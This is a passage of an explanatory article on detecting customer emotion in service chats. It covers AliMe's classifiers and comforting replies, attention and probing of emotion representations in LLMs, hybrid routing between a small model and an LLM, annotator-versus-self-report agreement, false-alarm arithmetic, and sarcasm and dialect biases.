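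Song and colleagues first built a classifier that sorted each chat into satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. On average, its results were more than 4% higher than customers' actual ratings. They attributed this to customers having different standards and so rating identical chats differently. If ten customers have the same chat and six are satisfied, a classifier that picks the most likely category marks all ten as satisfied.

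A regression model predicts a number instead of a category, so it can return 0.6 for each of the ten chats and get the average right. Alibaba's regression model came within 0.007 of the average customer rating and cut the variance of the earlier results by a third. This is useful to a manager tracking satisfaction across thousands of chats, but giving every chat 0.6 doesn't show which four customers were unhappy.

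A later Chinese dataset shows how easily emotion and satisfaction are confused. Shuangyong Song, who led the AliMe work, also co-wrote *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition*, which covers 90,000 telecom service conversations. The team derived the satisfaction labels from the emotion labels: gratitude became satisfied, no emotion became neutral, and everything else became dissatisfied. Graduate students then corrected errors. A model that predicts "satisfaction" on this dataset is therefore mostly predicting emotion again, and the best macro-F1 of 0.82 is weak evidence that a model can predict how customers would have rated the service.

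### Attention over the whole chat

GRUs and LSTMs have to squeeze everything they have read into a state of fixed size, and a detail from the first message may have faded by the twentieth. Transformers, the models behind LLMs, avoid this with attention, which connects each word directly to the others. Each word gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares one word's query with the keys of the words it can see, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

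Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the length of a key. Pajón-Sanmartín, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* that dividing by √*d* keeps training stable.

Suppose "fine" has a score of 2 with "can't" in the chatbot's last message and a score of 0 with three other words. The softmax then gives weights of 0.71 for "can't" and about 0.10 for each of the others, so the new numbers for "fine" come mostly from the refusal. The distance between "fine" and "can't" doesn't affect this calculation. A transformer repeats the process with many sets of weights and through many layers.

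Companies can use transformers to detect emotion in two main ways. The first is to fine-tune a model, often a fairly small encoder such as BERT, by training it further on labelled messages. The encoder reads a text and returns a probability for each label. The second is to prompt an LLM with a description of the task and a list of possible labels, which requires no training data.

Fine-tuning did much better than prompting in tests with older LLMs. Pajón-Sanmartín and colleagues found that fine-tuned models classified six emotions with at least 80% accuracy, while prompted LLMs such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 reached only about 50%. The prompted LLMs also reached 80% when they had to choose between two emotions. Those LLMs are well behind the ones available in late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

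A company can also fine-tune an LLM. In the telecom benchmark, Llama 3 had the best macro-F1 of eight fine-tuned models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, scoring 0.53 on seven emotion labels. An older embedding-based model scored 0.54. These scores are probably higher than the models would get in live service, because 96.3% of customer messages in the full dataset contain no emotion, and the team cut that share to about 21% for the experiment.

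### Agents that adapt without a label

An LLM that writes the reply may not need an emotion label at all. Its reply can draw on both the customer's "fine, thanks" and the refusal that came before it. It can apologise and offer to find a colleague without a classifier returning "annoyance" or a threshold triggering the apology. This removes a step that can fail, but it leaves the company without a label to log or a false-alarm rate to measure. A company that wants those has to ask the LLM for a label too or run a separate detector, as Alibaba did on Taobao.

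Researchers have started to look for the missing label inside the models. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small LLM with 28 layers. They fed it 4,000 short descriptions of situations that people had written for ten emotions, and recorded the values each layer produced. They then used a method called probing, training a logistic regression on each layer's values to predict the emotion. Layer 11 did best, with 63.6% accuracy compared with 10% for chance, and layers 8 to 17 were about as good. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 54.6%, so most of that performance was available from vocabulary alone.

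The team also had the model act as a medical assistant and reply to 200 messages. While writing its replies, the model gave emotional words 1.89 times as much attention as the other words in the user's message. The extra attention was strongest in layers 10 to 15, which overlap with the layers where probing worked best. The researchers point out that showing these words influenced the replies would take an experiment that alters them.

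The replies resembled the user's emotion less than the messages did. Average similarity to the target emotion fell from 0.239 to 0.125, with the largest drops for "furious" and "angry", though it rose slightly for "grateful". Bollepally and colleagues describe this as the reply only partly preserving the emotion, but it could also be politeness, since a service chatbot should respond warmly to thanks but shouldn't return a customer's anger.

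*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model that runs a general-purpose assistant. Researchers at Anthropic had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector. Adding these vectors to the activations while the model was running changed what it wrote, so the vectors play a part in producing the text. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean the model feels anything.

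The team found that the model has one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated, set for the other party's. When a text mentions someone again, the model uses attention to retrieve the emotion that earlier words attached to that person, rather than keeping it constantly active as a GRU might. The team also found a pattern for deflected emotion, such as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. A customer's "Fine, thanks" after a refusal might be an example, although the team did not test customer chats.

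A company could try to read these internal patterns instead of a classifier's output. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that probes trained on artificial text work well on real text, and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the patterns help estimate how uncertain an emotion label is. But a vector may measure something other than the user's feelings. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user says they feel great after taking a painkiller and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the vector for "terrified" became more active, though the user's words were just as cheerful. The vector reflected the danger of the situation, so software that read it as the user's emotion would have been wrong.

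### Calling an LLM only when the small model is unsure

Running an LLM on every message adds expense and delay. *When to Call an LLM* (Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from the contact-centre software company Five9, proposes using one only for the hard cases. The system first runs a small model that combines several sets of decision trees. This model uses an embedding of the current message, the average embedding of the five messages before it, and a marker for whether the speaker has changed. If the probability of its top label reaches a threshold, the system keeps that label. Otherwise, it sends the message and the five previous ones to GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model.

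The team tested this on three public datasets, IEMOCAP (acted dialogues), MELD (dialogue from a television series) and CMU-MOSI (video blogs, labeled only for sentiment). The scores below are weighted F1, which is the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is. Costs are per million messages.

| Dataset | Small model | LLM | Hybrid | Share sent to LLM | Hybrid cost | LLM cost |
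|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.595 | 0.536 | 0.620 | 45.4% | $82 | $170 |
| MELD | 0.561 | 0.631 | 0.643 | 57.5% | $61 | $99 |
| CMU-MOSI | 0.725 | 0.814 | 0.824 | 58.6% | $85 | $138 |

The small model alone costs $10 per million. The hybrid came first on all three datasets, but its lead on CMU-MOSI could easily be due to chance. The hybrid saves money, but not much in absolute terms. AliMe's 95.4 million questions in April 2020 would have cost roughly $5,800 to $8,100 with the hybrid and $9,400 to $16,200 with the LLM alone. Delay may matter more to a company of that size, because the small model answers in under a hundredth of a second, while an LLM call can take a second or more.

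The design depends on the small model's probabilities being honest, so that messages it labels with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Researchers call this calibration. A common measure sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵍ / *N*) × |accuracyᵍ − confidenceᵍ|

Here *n*ᵍ is the number of predictions in group *g* and *N* is the total. The error was low, between 0.025 and 0.046 on the three datasets. The small model was slightly underconfident. On IEMOCAP, its average confidence was 59.2% and its accuracy was 62.8%. This causes some unnecessary LLM calls, but it is safer than overconfidence, which would lead the system to keep wrong labels.

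A model can be well calibrated overall and still handle rare emotions poorly. MELD's test set has 118 messages that express disgust or fear, and the small model chose one of those labels only twice. If it is confident that a frightened message is neutral, the message never reaches the LLM. Udayagiri and colleagues also called the LLM whenever the rare emotions' combined probability was above 0.05. This raised macro-F1 by 4.1 points but required more calls and slightly lowered weighted F1. A bank that worries about frightened customers might accept that trade-off.

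Both models did worse when a speaker's emotion had just changed. On IEMOCAP, the small model's score fell from 0.687 on stable turns to 0.464 on turns where the emotion changed, and the LLM's fell from 0.583 to 0.473. The LLM also did worse than the small model in long conversations, which the team attributes to LLMs losing track of earlier turns. That explanation is doubtful here because the LLM received only five earlier messages, however long the conversation was.

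The team chose each threshold on the same test data it used to report the scores, which makes the hybrid look better than it would in a new setting. In simulations, choosing the threshold from 200 labelled messages usually lowered the score by less than a point, and the hybrid still beat both models in 76 to 88% of runs. When the researchers replaced the small model with a stronger fine-tuned transformer, the hybrid's advantage on IEMOCAP was no longer statistically significant. They had no contact-centre chats to test on, so the hybrid's performance with real customers is unknown.

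### Forecasting the customer's next emotion

All these detectors work on messages the customer has already sent, so they can flag anger only after the customer has seen the reply that caused it. Labat and colleagues argue that service software should predict how the customer will feel next, so that a chatbot or staff member can change their approach beforehand. They used EmoWOZ-CS to test how well current models do this.

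The task is to predict the emotion of the customer's next turn before the customer writes it. The researchers fine-tuned encoders on 7,349 examples in Dutch and English, and never tested a model on a participant whose chats it had trained on. One encoder took only the operator's latest turn as input, and another took only the customer's previous turn. A combined version used a weighted sum of the two encoders' scores. For comparison, they also trained a detector that could read the customer's next turn itself, and gave GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, both earlier turns and an instruction without examples.

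| Method | Accuracy, Dutch | Accuracy, English | Macro-F1, Dutch | Macro-F1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection from the turn itself | 74.4% | 73.9% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Forecast from operator's latest turn | 53.2% | 53.1% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Forecast from customer's previous turn | 48.5% | 49.1% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Combined forecast | 54.9% | 54.9% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 nano forecast | 15.9% | 21.4% | 0.13 | 0.15 |

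About 50% of the customer turns were neutral, so a program that always predicted neutral would be right about half the time. The best forecast beat that by only about five percentage points. Forecasts of valence were right 65 to 66% of the time, which is hardly better than predicting the middle score of 3 every time, because 65% of turns had that score.

The operator's latest turn predicted the customer's next emotion better than the customer's previous turn did, and combining the two added at most two points of accuracy. Assuming that the customer's emotion would stay the same was right only a little over a third of the time. This suggests that a customer's next emotion depends heavily on the reply they get, which would be useful to a company because it controls the reply. A chatbot could draft several answers and send the one with the lowest predicted anger. But the operators were steering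 conversations towards set endings, so their turns may have been better predictors of emotion than ordinary service replies.

The methods rank differently on anger. GPT-5 nano, despite its poor accuracy, had an F1 of 0.24 in Dutch and 0.27 in English, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the combined forecast. It predicted neutral much less often, so it gave fewer correct answers overall but identified more of the angry turns. Labat and colleagues suggest that it may have detected annoyance that customers felt but didn't express in writing, which would count as an error under their labels. Even the detector that read the turn itself reached only 0.38 and 0.40 on anger.

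The forecasts used at most two turns of context, and the researchers recommend models that use the whole chat and track who said what. If a customer says "fine, thanks" after a third failed attempt at a refund, a model limited to the last two turns would miss some of the warning signs.

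## How often the detected emotion matches what the customer feels

Researchers usually score an emotion detector against labels chosen by annotators, who can't check what the customer felt. If a customer writes "fine, thanks" after a third failed attempt at a refund, one annotator might label the message as gratitude and two others as annoyance, while the customer would say they felt resigned. A detector's accuracy can be high or low depending on whether researchers compare its output with a single annotator's labels, the labels most annotators agree on, or customers' self-reports.

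### What participants in EmoWOZ-CS reported

EmoWOZ-CS includes self-reports of emotion, which most collections of labelled conversations lack. To build it, Labat and colleagues recruited 179 people, most of them aged 18 to 26, to play customers in 12 written chats each. This produced 2,148 dialogues about airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecom companies. The researchers told participants they would chat with automated agents, but student workers wrote the replies. By the end, about a quarter of the participants strongly suspected this or were sure of it.

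After the chats, participants chose emotion labels for their own messages in the first one. Three annotators labelled the same messages, 838 in all. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much people disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 messages as annoyed, but have only four of those messages in common. They disagree on 12 messages, compared with about 18 if they had marked messages at random, so alpha is about 0.33. They still agree on 88% of the messages, because both leave most of them unmarked.

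Annotators agreed moderately with each other on emotion labels (alpha = 0.61). Alpha was 0.58 for valence, 0.50 for arousal and only 0.31 for dominance. Annotators agreed much less with participants, with an average alpha of 0.21.

The table compares five labels. The overlap column shows how many of the messages given a label by either the annotator or the participant were given that label by both. The last column shows results for a detector that Labat and colleagues trained on annotators' labels and tested on Dutch messages.

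| Label | Alpha among annotators | Overlap between annotators and participants | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.96 | 28% | 0.90 |
| Neutral | 0.65 | 41% | 0.86 |
| Anger | 0.55 | 23% | 0.38 |
| Joy | 0.46 | 13% | 0.48 |
| Annoyance | 0.31 | 15% | 0.11 |

Annotators almost always agreed on gratitude, and the detector predicted their labels well. But in 56% of the cases where either the annotator or the writer chose gratitude, only the annotator did. People often type "thanks" out of politeness, and annotators probably relied on the word. AliMe's precision of 0.997 on gratitude also measures agreement with annotators' labels, so it doesn't show that 997 of every 1,000 flagged customers felt grateful.

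Fear, by contrast, was usually missed. In more than 70% of the cases where anyone chose fear, only the participant did. The detector's F1 score for fear was zero, so a bank using it to find frightened customers would have found almost none.

For real customers, the gap may be smaller than an alpha of 0.21 suggests. The annotators had training in the labels and the participants did not, so some of the disagreement is about what the labels mean. For example, in 91% of the cases of desire, only the annotators used that label, perhaps because people who ask for a refund don't think of wanting it as an emotion. Participants also finished all 12 chats, which took about an hour and a half, before labelling any of them. Most importantly, they were role-playing, so they could write an angry message about a missing refund without being angry, and may not have known whether to report their own emotion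 or the character's.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested models trained on observers' labels against people's self-reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 for valence and about zero for activation (arousal). The valence score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the content was personally significant to the speaker. The study wasn't about service chats, but it suggests that valence may be easier to detect in a real complaint than in a role-played one.

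### Self-reports outside customer service

Studies of other kinds of writing also find a large gap between detected and felt emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. For each post, five LLMs and six readers from a larger pool also labelled the emotions, using the 27 GoEmotions categories and neutral.

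| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The LLMs did better than either group of readers, mainly because they found more of the emotions that writers reported. This weakens the assumption that a person would read the customer better than software. But their score of 0.40 is still low, and most of the emotions they named were not ones the writer had chosen. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may do better.

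These posts were real, so role-playing wasn't a problem. But writers were asked which emotions they believed the post expressed. A writer who was upset but hid it might have left that out, so the match with what writers felt could be even worse. More than half of the posts also included images, which a service chatbot usually doesn't have.

Researchers can avoid self-reports by putting people in a known mood. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) describes an experiment that assigned people at random to a happy, neutral or sad mood and analysed what they wrote. Common text measures captured only a small part of the writers' happiness and sadness, and ready-made models also did poorly. The models are old, but even better ones can detect a mood from a message only if it has affected the wording.

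### How often annotators agree

If annotators disagree about a message, a detector can't match all of them. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments in the GoEmotions dataset.

Emotion is not much easier to label in conversations, even though annotators can see the earlier turns. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, had four people relabel 200 messages from each of four standard benchmarks. With the original label counted as a fifth, at least four of the five labels matched for only 35% of the messages, and many of those messages were neutral. Agreement was mostly weaker for fear, disgust and sadness.

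Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha, was 0.43 for MELD, 0.29 for DailyDialog, 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.14 for EmoryNLP. MELD's annotators worked from more than text, which may be why its kappa was highest.

These figures probably understate agreement in service chats, because the researchers made sure their sample included every emotion, even rare ones, while most service messages are neutral and easier to agree on. The benchmarks consist largely of acted scenes, television scripts and dialogues for English learners. Real service chats cover fewer topics, but Labat and colleagues point out that they are also noisier and have a more uneven mix of emotions. A model's benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects emotion in service chats.

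On DailyDialog, four LLMs' labels differed from the original labels for about 45 to 50% of messages with negations or exclamation marks. "I'm not angry, I just want my parcel!" has both, and annotators might label it as anger, annoyance, desire or simple urgency. Ben Khalifa and colleagues found that ambiguous messages in EmoryNLP often had an unclear purpose or several purposes, and often contained no emotional words.

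They then counted an LLM's answer as correct if it matched any of the human labels. Eight LLMs got between 70% and 97% right. This supports the view that many apparent errors are reasonable readings, but the test is very lenient. If five people give a message three different labels from a list of seven, a random guess has a 43% chance of being right. A company also has to pick one reply, and a customer whose feelings were misread won't be satisfied just because someone else might have read the message the same way.

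### What newer models get wrong

The models in the re-annotation study, such as LLaMA-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, were not the strongest available in 2026. Inoshita and colleagues tested two more recent small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two older open models. They sampled each model 40 times on 2,000 GoEmotions comments and compared the mix of answers with the mix of human labels.

GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B all overdetected negative emotion. They labelled text as disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, as annoyance about 10 points more often, and as neutral 12 to 14 points less often. A service chatbot with this bias would comfort customers who were only asking a question. The models' labels matched the human labels best for gratitude. As in EmoWOZ-CS, the models did better on emotions that people express with obvious words.

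The models were also poor at predicting which comments people would disagree about. The correlation between human and model uncertainty was about 0.2 for all four, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model fine-tuned on GoEmotions. A prompted LLM therefore may not give varied answers when a message is ambiguous. Fine-tuning a model on a company's own labelled chats may help more than buying a larger one.

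Larger models also struggle when a text doesn't state the emotion. In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) used GPT-5.2 to generate 1,000 short scenes in which one event pleases one person and upsets another. They banned about 70 emotional words and phrases from the scenes. Models had to choose one of five positive emotions for the first person and one of five negative emotions for the second.

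GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, did best of seven LLMs, with a macro-F1 of 0.67. The two human annotators scored 0.93, but that score is inflated because they created the correct answers themselves by settling their disagreements. Before that discussion, they had chosen the same emotion for 84% of the pleased people and 89% of the upset ones. The real gap is probably smaller, but GPT-5.5 still made many mistakes even though it was told whether each emotion was positive or negative.

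Many of these mistakes would matter little in customer service. GPT-5.5 chose relief far too often and found only 20% of joy cases and 36% of gratitude cases, but a chatbot can reply in much the same way to relieved and grateful customers. The model's F1 was 0.70 for anger and 0.89 for fear. The fear score is far above the zero in EmoWOZ-CS, but every frightened person in these scenes faced a clear threat. Customers may not mention the threat, for example when they ask how to block a card without saying it was stolen.

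Ready-made emotion classifiers did far worse. One, ModernBERT-large, scored 0.80 on GoEmotions comments with the same ten emotions but 0.29 on the scenes. Part of that drop is because each scene has two people, which the classifier wasn't trained to handle. A complaint can also involve two people, as in "my mother is terrified, and I'm furious that nobody has rung her back".

### Why rare emotions produce so many false alarms

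When few messages are emotional, false alarms can make up a large share of the messages a detector flags, even if it seldom flags a neutral one. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are emotional, the same 5% share as in AliMe's questions. A detector with 85% recall flags 425 of them. If it also flags 2% of the other 9,500 messages, it raises 190 false alarms. Its precision is then 425 / (425 + 190), or 69%.

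If *r* is recall, *f* is the false alarm rate and *s* is the share of messages that are emotional, then

precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*))

A detector's precision can rise or fall with the share of emotional messages, even if the detector stays the same. In this table, only that share changes, while recall stays at 85% and the false alarm rate at 2%.

| Emotional messages in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
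|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,250 | 100 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 1,700 | 160 | 91% |
| 500 | 425 | 190 | 69% |
| 100 | 85 | 198 | 30% |

The bottom row is realistic for a single emotion such as fear, which appeared in 1.2% of the customer messages in EmoWOZ-CS. A company that called every customer flagged as frightened would mostly be calling people who weren't frightened.

A published precision is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers describe the test data. Suppose a paper reports a precision of 90%, close to AliMe's overall score, and the detector's recall is 85%. If half of the test messages were emotional, the false alarm rate was about 9.4%, and precision would fall to 32% in a live service where 5% of messages are emotional. If only 5% of the test messages were emotional, the false alarm rate was about 0.5%, and precision in the same service would stay at 90%.

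A buyer can ask a vendor for the false alarm rate on neutral messages and the number of neutral messages in the test. With those figures, the recall, and the share of its own messages that are emotional, the buyer can estimate precision. It can also label a random sample of its own chats, but the sample has to be fairly large, since 1,000 messages would contain only about 50 emotional ones and perhaps ten that express fear.

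### Sarcasm and politeness

Sarcastic customers write the opposite of what they mean, as in "Brilliant, another three weeks". *Sarc7* (2025), a benchmark with seven types of sarcasm, notes that LLMs generally classify sarcasm poorly because it depends on intent, tone and shared context. A detector given only "Brilliant" and an exclamation mark may return joy. It is more likely to identify the emotion correctly if its input includes earlier messages in which the company twice promised delivery.

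A larger model will not necessarily understand sarcasm, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025). The survey also cites a study of texts about the nuclear industry in which models specialised in the topic struggled with sarcasm, while general models did better. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own subject should therefore test sarcasm separately.

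Sarcasm also varies by country. *BESSTIE* (2024) tests sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, Indian and British English. The survey reports that models trained on varieties such as British or Australian English do worse on varieties such as Indian English, especially on sarcasm. *Nek Minit* (2025) gave a model sarcastic texts from *BESSTIE* and let it answer that it needed more context instead of guessing. A service chatbot could likewise ask a plain question about the order before responding to an emotion. These studies did not measure sarcasm in service chats, so its effect on a company's error rate is unknown.

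Politeness causes a similar problem, with less obvious clues. In EmoWOZ-CS, some participants reported annoyance in messages that annotators labelled as neutral. If an angry customer writes "Could you please check again?", the text gives an annotator or detector little sign of the anger. Customers who follow stricter norms of politeness may therefore get fewer apologies and fewer transfers to staff than blunt customers with the same problem, although the studies here did not test this.

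*CULEMO* (2025) found that LLMs' accuracy at predicting emotions varied with the country and the language of the prompt. Models did better when they only had to choose a sentiment, with GPT-4's accuracy for Hindi rising by 22%. English prompts worked substantially better for languages with little training data. *BRIGHTER* (2025), which covers 28 languages, also found that LLMs did better with English prompts. A company that serves customers in several languages could write its instructions in English and use sentiment instead where emotion labels are unreliable.

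### Dialect and second-language writing

The clearest measured gap is for African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared emotion models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many AAVE features. For those tweets, the labels treated as correct came only from African American annotators who spoke AAVE.

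SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets with few features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and in 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger less often overall, but its error rate was 2.8 times as high on AAVE, where it also missed joy four times as often. Profanity partly explains this, because it influenced the models and annotators who didn't speak AAVE more than it influenced annotators who did. The models generally agreed more with the annotators who didn't speak AAVE, so a company that tests a detector against such annotators could miss the problem.

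The exact rates may not apply to a service chatbot. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, customers may swear less at a company than on Twitter, and only three annotators spoke AAVE. The researchers counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo gave it a score of at least 0.05. A threshold as high as AliMe's 0.625 would produce fewer false alarms in both groups, although the gap between them could remain. GPT-4o-mini's results don't depend on that threshold, and its gap was even larger in relative terms.

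Standard tests are unlikely to reveal such gaps. Most benchmarks are in Standard American English, according to a BESSTIE researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre in Australia. Companies can check for gaps by asking annotators who know a dialect to label a sample of chats, then comparing the false alarm rates. Adding a customer's demographic details to the prompt improved LLMs' labels only slightly in a study by Li and colleagues, and a company would have to collect those details first.

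There is much less evidence about people writing in a second language. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six LLMs rated Japanese texts by non-native writers lower, as native readers did. The gap was largest for fluency and smallest for solidarity, roughly how close or friendly a writer seems. These ratings measure attitudes to the writer, not emotion, but a model that rates non-native writing as less friendly might also rate it as angrier. The 2020 mood experiment found no evidence that writers' native language affected how well text measures captured their mood. Neither study shows how often a service chatbot misreads second-language customers.

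### Predicting complaints instead of feelings

An anger label can help staff decide which chats to look at first if customers whose messages get the label often complain or contact the company again, even if some of them were only tired. A company using the label this way could reasonably argue that it doesn't need to know what customers feel, but it has to compare the labels with later complaints and repeat contacts. Agreement with annotators doesn't matter much for this use.

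Most of the existing evidence is about satisfaction. The 2015 study of chat logs and the one by Yom-Tov and colleagues linked sentiment to customers' later ratings and reports, so emotional wording carries useful information about how a chat went. But few customers leave ratings, and those who do may differ from those who complain. In their work on Twitter, Labat and colleagues list finding urgent cases and keeping customers from leaving among the uses of emotion detection, but they do not test whether the labels predict which cases are urgent or which customers will leave.

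An emotion label also has to be more informative than simpler signals, such as the number of messages in a chat. In EmoWOZ-CS, chats that operators were steering towards a bad ending were more likely to run very long, some to more than 40 messages, while most others had about seven to ten. Counting messages takes almost no computation and doesn't depend on a customer's dialect.

Suppose 2% of all chats lead to a complaint, compared with 8% of chats with an anger label and 8% of long chats. To see whether the label adds information beyond chat length, the company should compare long chats with and without the label. Complaint rates of 12% and 6%, respectively, would show that it does. If both rates were 8%, the company could count messages instead of using the label.

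The company should run this test before it acts on the labels. Otherwise, if a staff member responds to an anger label and fixes the problem, the customer may never complain, and the correct label will look wrong. The company should also compare results across dialects. If the detector wrongly labels messages in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as angry twice as often as other messages, staff will spend time on calm AAVE speakers while angry customers who write in other dialects wait.

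## What the chatbot does once it has detected an emotion

When software labels a refund complaint as angry, the chatbot can reply more sympathetically or pass the chat to a member of staff. Alibaba has tried both on a large scale, with comforting replies from AliMe and a Taobao experiment in which an AI system handed frustrated customers to staff.

### How AliMe chooses a comforting reply

AliMe has three sets of prepared replies and tries the most specific set first. That set contains 649 common questions, each with its own reply. To build it, Song and colleagues grouped similar questions from the logs of the chatbot and human staff. Service experts then picked out frequent questions that called for comfort but didn't fit a topic, or that needed more than a general reply about the topic. They wrote the replies by reworking what staff had said to earlier customers. One reply is for customers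 who complain that the chatbot itself is bad.

When a customer sends AliMe an emotional question, a search engine retrieves up to 20 of the 649 questions, and a matching model scores how closely each one resembles the customer's. AliMe sends the prepared reply only if the best score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.88. The threshold has to be strict because similar questions can need different answers. For example, the experts marked "The seller does not refund" and "Seller does not refund shipping charge" as a mismatch.

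If nothing matches, AliMe combines the emotion label with one of 35 topics, such as slow delivery, poor service or an overdue refund. The experts wrote several replies for each combination, and AliMe picks one at random. The customer whose refund was due on the 3rd might get an apology for the long wait. But this only works if both labels are right. With a precision of 0.903 for emotions and 0.817 for topics, both would be right about 74% of the time if the errors are independent, and some customers would get sympathy for a problem they don't have.

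If the question has no clear topic, AliMe falls back on a general reply to the emotion.

| What the reply is based on | Share of emotional questions |
|---|---|
| A match with one of 649 prepared questions | 21.64% |
| Emotion and topic | 26.69% |
| Emotion alone | 51.67% |

More than half of the emotional questions therefore got the vaguest kind of reply. Song and colleagues explain that most questions were very short and mentioned no particular subject. A customer who writes "This is useless!" may have described a missing refund one message earlier, but AliMe's classifier didn't take that message as input.

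### Why AliMe's rise in satisfaction is weak evidence

Users rated about 1,500 AliMe chats a day, choosing "very satisfied", "so-so" or "unsatisfied". Song and colleagues analysed almost 20,000 labelled chats from 15 October to 15 November 2020. The comforting replies went live about two weeks into this period. Among chats with negative emotions, 21.4% were rated "very satisfied" without the replies and 30.1% with them. Among chats with gratitude, the shares were 58.9% and 72.3%.

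If 5% of the chats contained negative emotions, the first comparison used about 1,000 chats, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap of 8.7 percentage points. Song and colleagues describe no control group, so they apparently compared chats before the launch on 31 October with chats after it. The timing is a bigger problem than chance because the later period includes Alibaba's sale on 11 November.

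A big sale changes who contacts a company and why. Suppose that 40% of upset customers with a simple problem, such as a coupon that won't load, end up very satisfied, compared with 10% of those with a hard problem, such as a lost parcel. If the share with simple problems rose from 38% to 67% during the sale, overall satisfaction would rise from 21.4% to 30.1% even if the comforting replies did nothing. That would be a large shift in the mix of problems, and the sale could also have lowered satisfaction by overloading couriers, so its true effect could be smaller or larger than 8.7 points.

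Song and colleagues don't report satisfaction among customers who showed no emotion. These customers got no comforting replies, so if their satisfaction also rose after 31 October, something other than the replies was probably responsible. Alibaba could also have estimated the replies' effect directly by withholding them from a random tenth of emotional customers.

The 13.4-point rise among grateful customers is a further reason for caution, because it was larger than the rise among upset customers, who need comfort more. A friendly answer may have made grateful customers more generous with their ratings, or customers in general may have been more satisfied in those weeks.

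### Experiments with cheerful and sympathetic chatbots

Experiments avoid the problem of timing by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ in tone. *Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) tested cheerful agents, which used words such as "delighted" and "happy" and more exclamation marks. In the first experiment, 155 people asked for help with an item missing from an order. Cheerfulness improved their opinion of the service if they believed they were chatting with a human employee, but had no effect if they believed they were chatting with a chatbot.

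The researchers argue that a chatbot's cheerfulness can spread to the customer, but can also lower their opinion of the service because customers don't expect a machine to have emotions. Which effect is stronger depends on the customer. In the second experiment, described in Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service*, 88 people imagined returning a textbook. The cheerful chatbot appealed more to people who wanted a friendly relationship with the agent, but it made the experience worse for people who saw the exchange as a transaction. A third experiment with 177 students supported the explanation about expectations.

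These chatbots were cheerful whatever the customer's mood, so the results don't show how people react when a chatbot responds to their own emotion. *Bots with Empathy*, a more recent study described by the University of South Florida (2026), examined this using chatbots that acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions. The replies often triggered reactance, a negative reaction people have when they feel someone is threatening their control or crossing a boundary. Customers disliked the idea that software could recognise their emotions and respond to them. They judged the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service.

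One of the study's three experiments used a live LLM chatbot, so the result doesn't depend entirely on older scripted chatbots. Empathy from a human employee still helped, according to the University of South Florida, so a company can't assume that the comforting phrases its staff use will work equally well in a chatbot.

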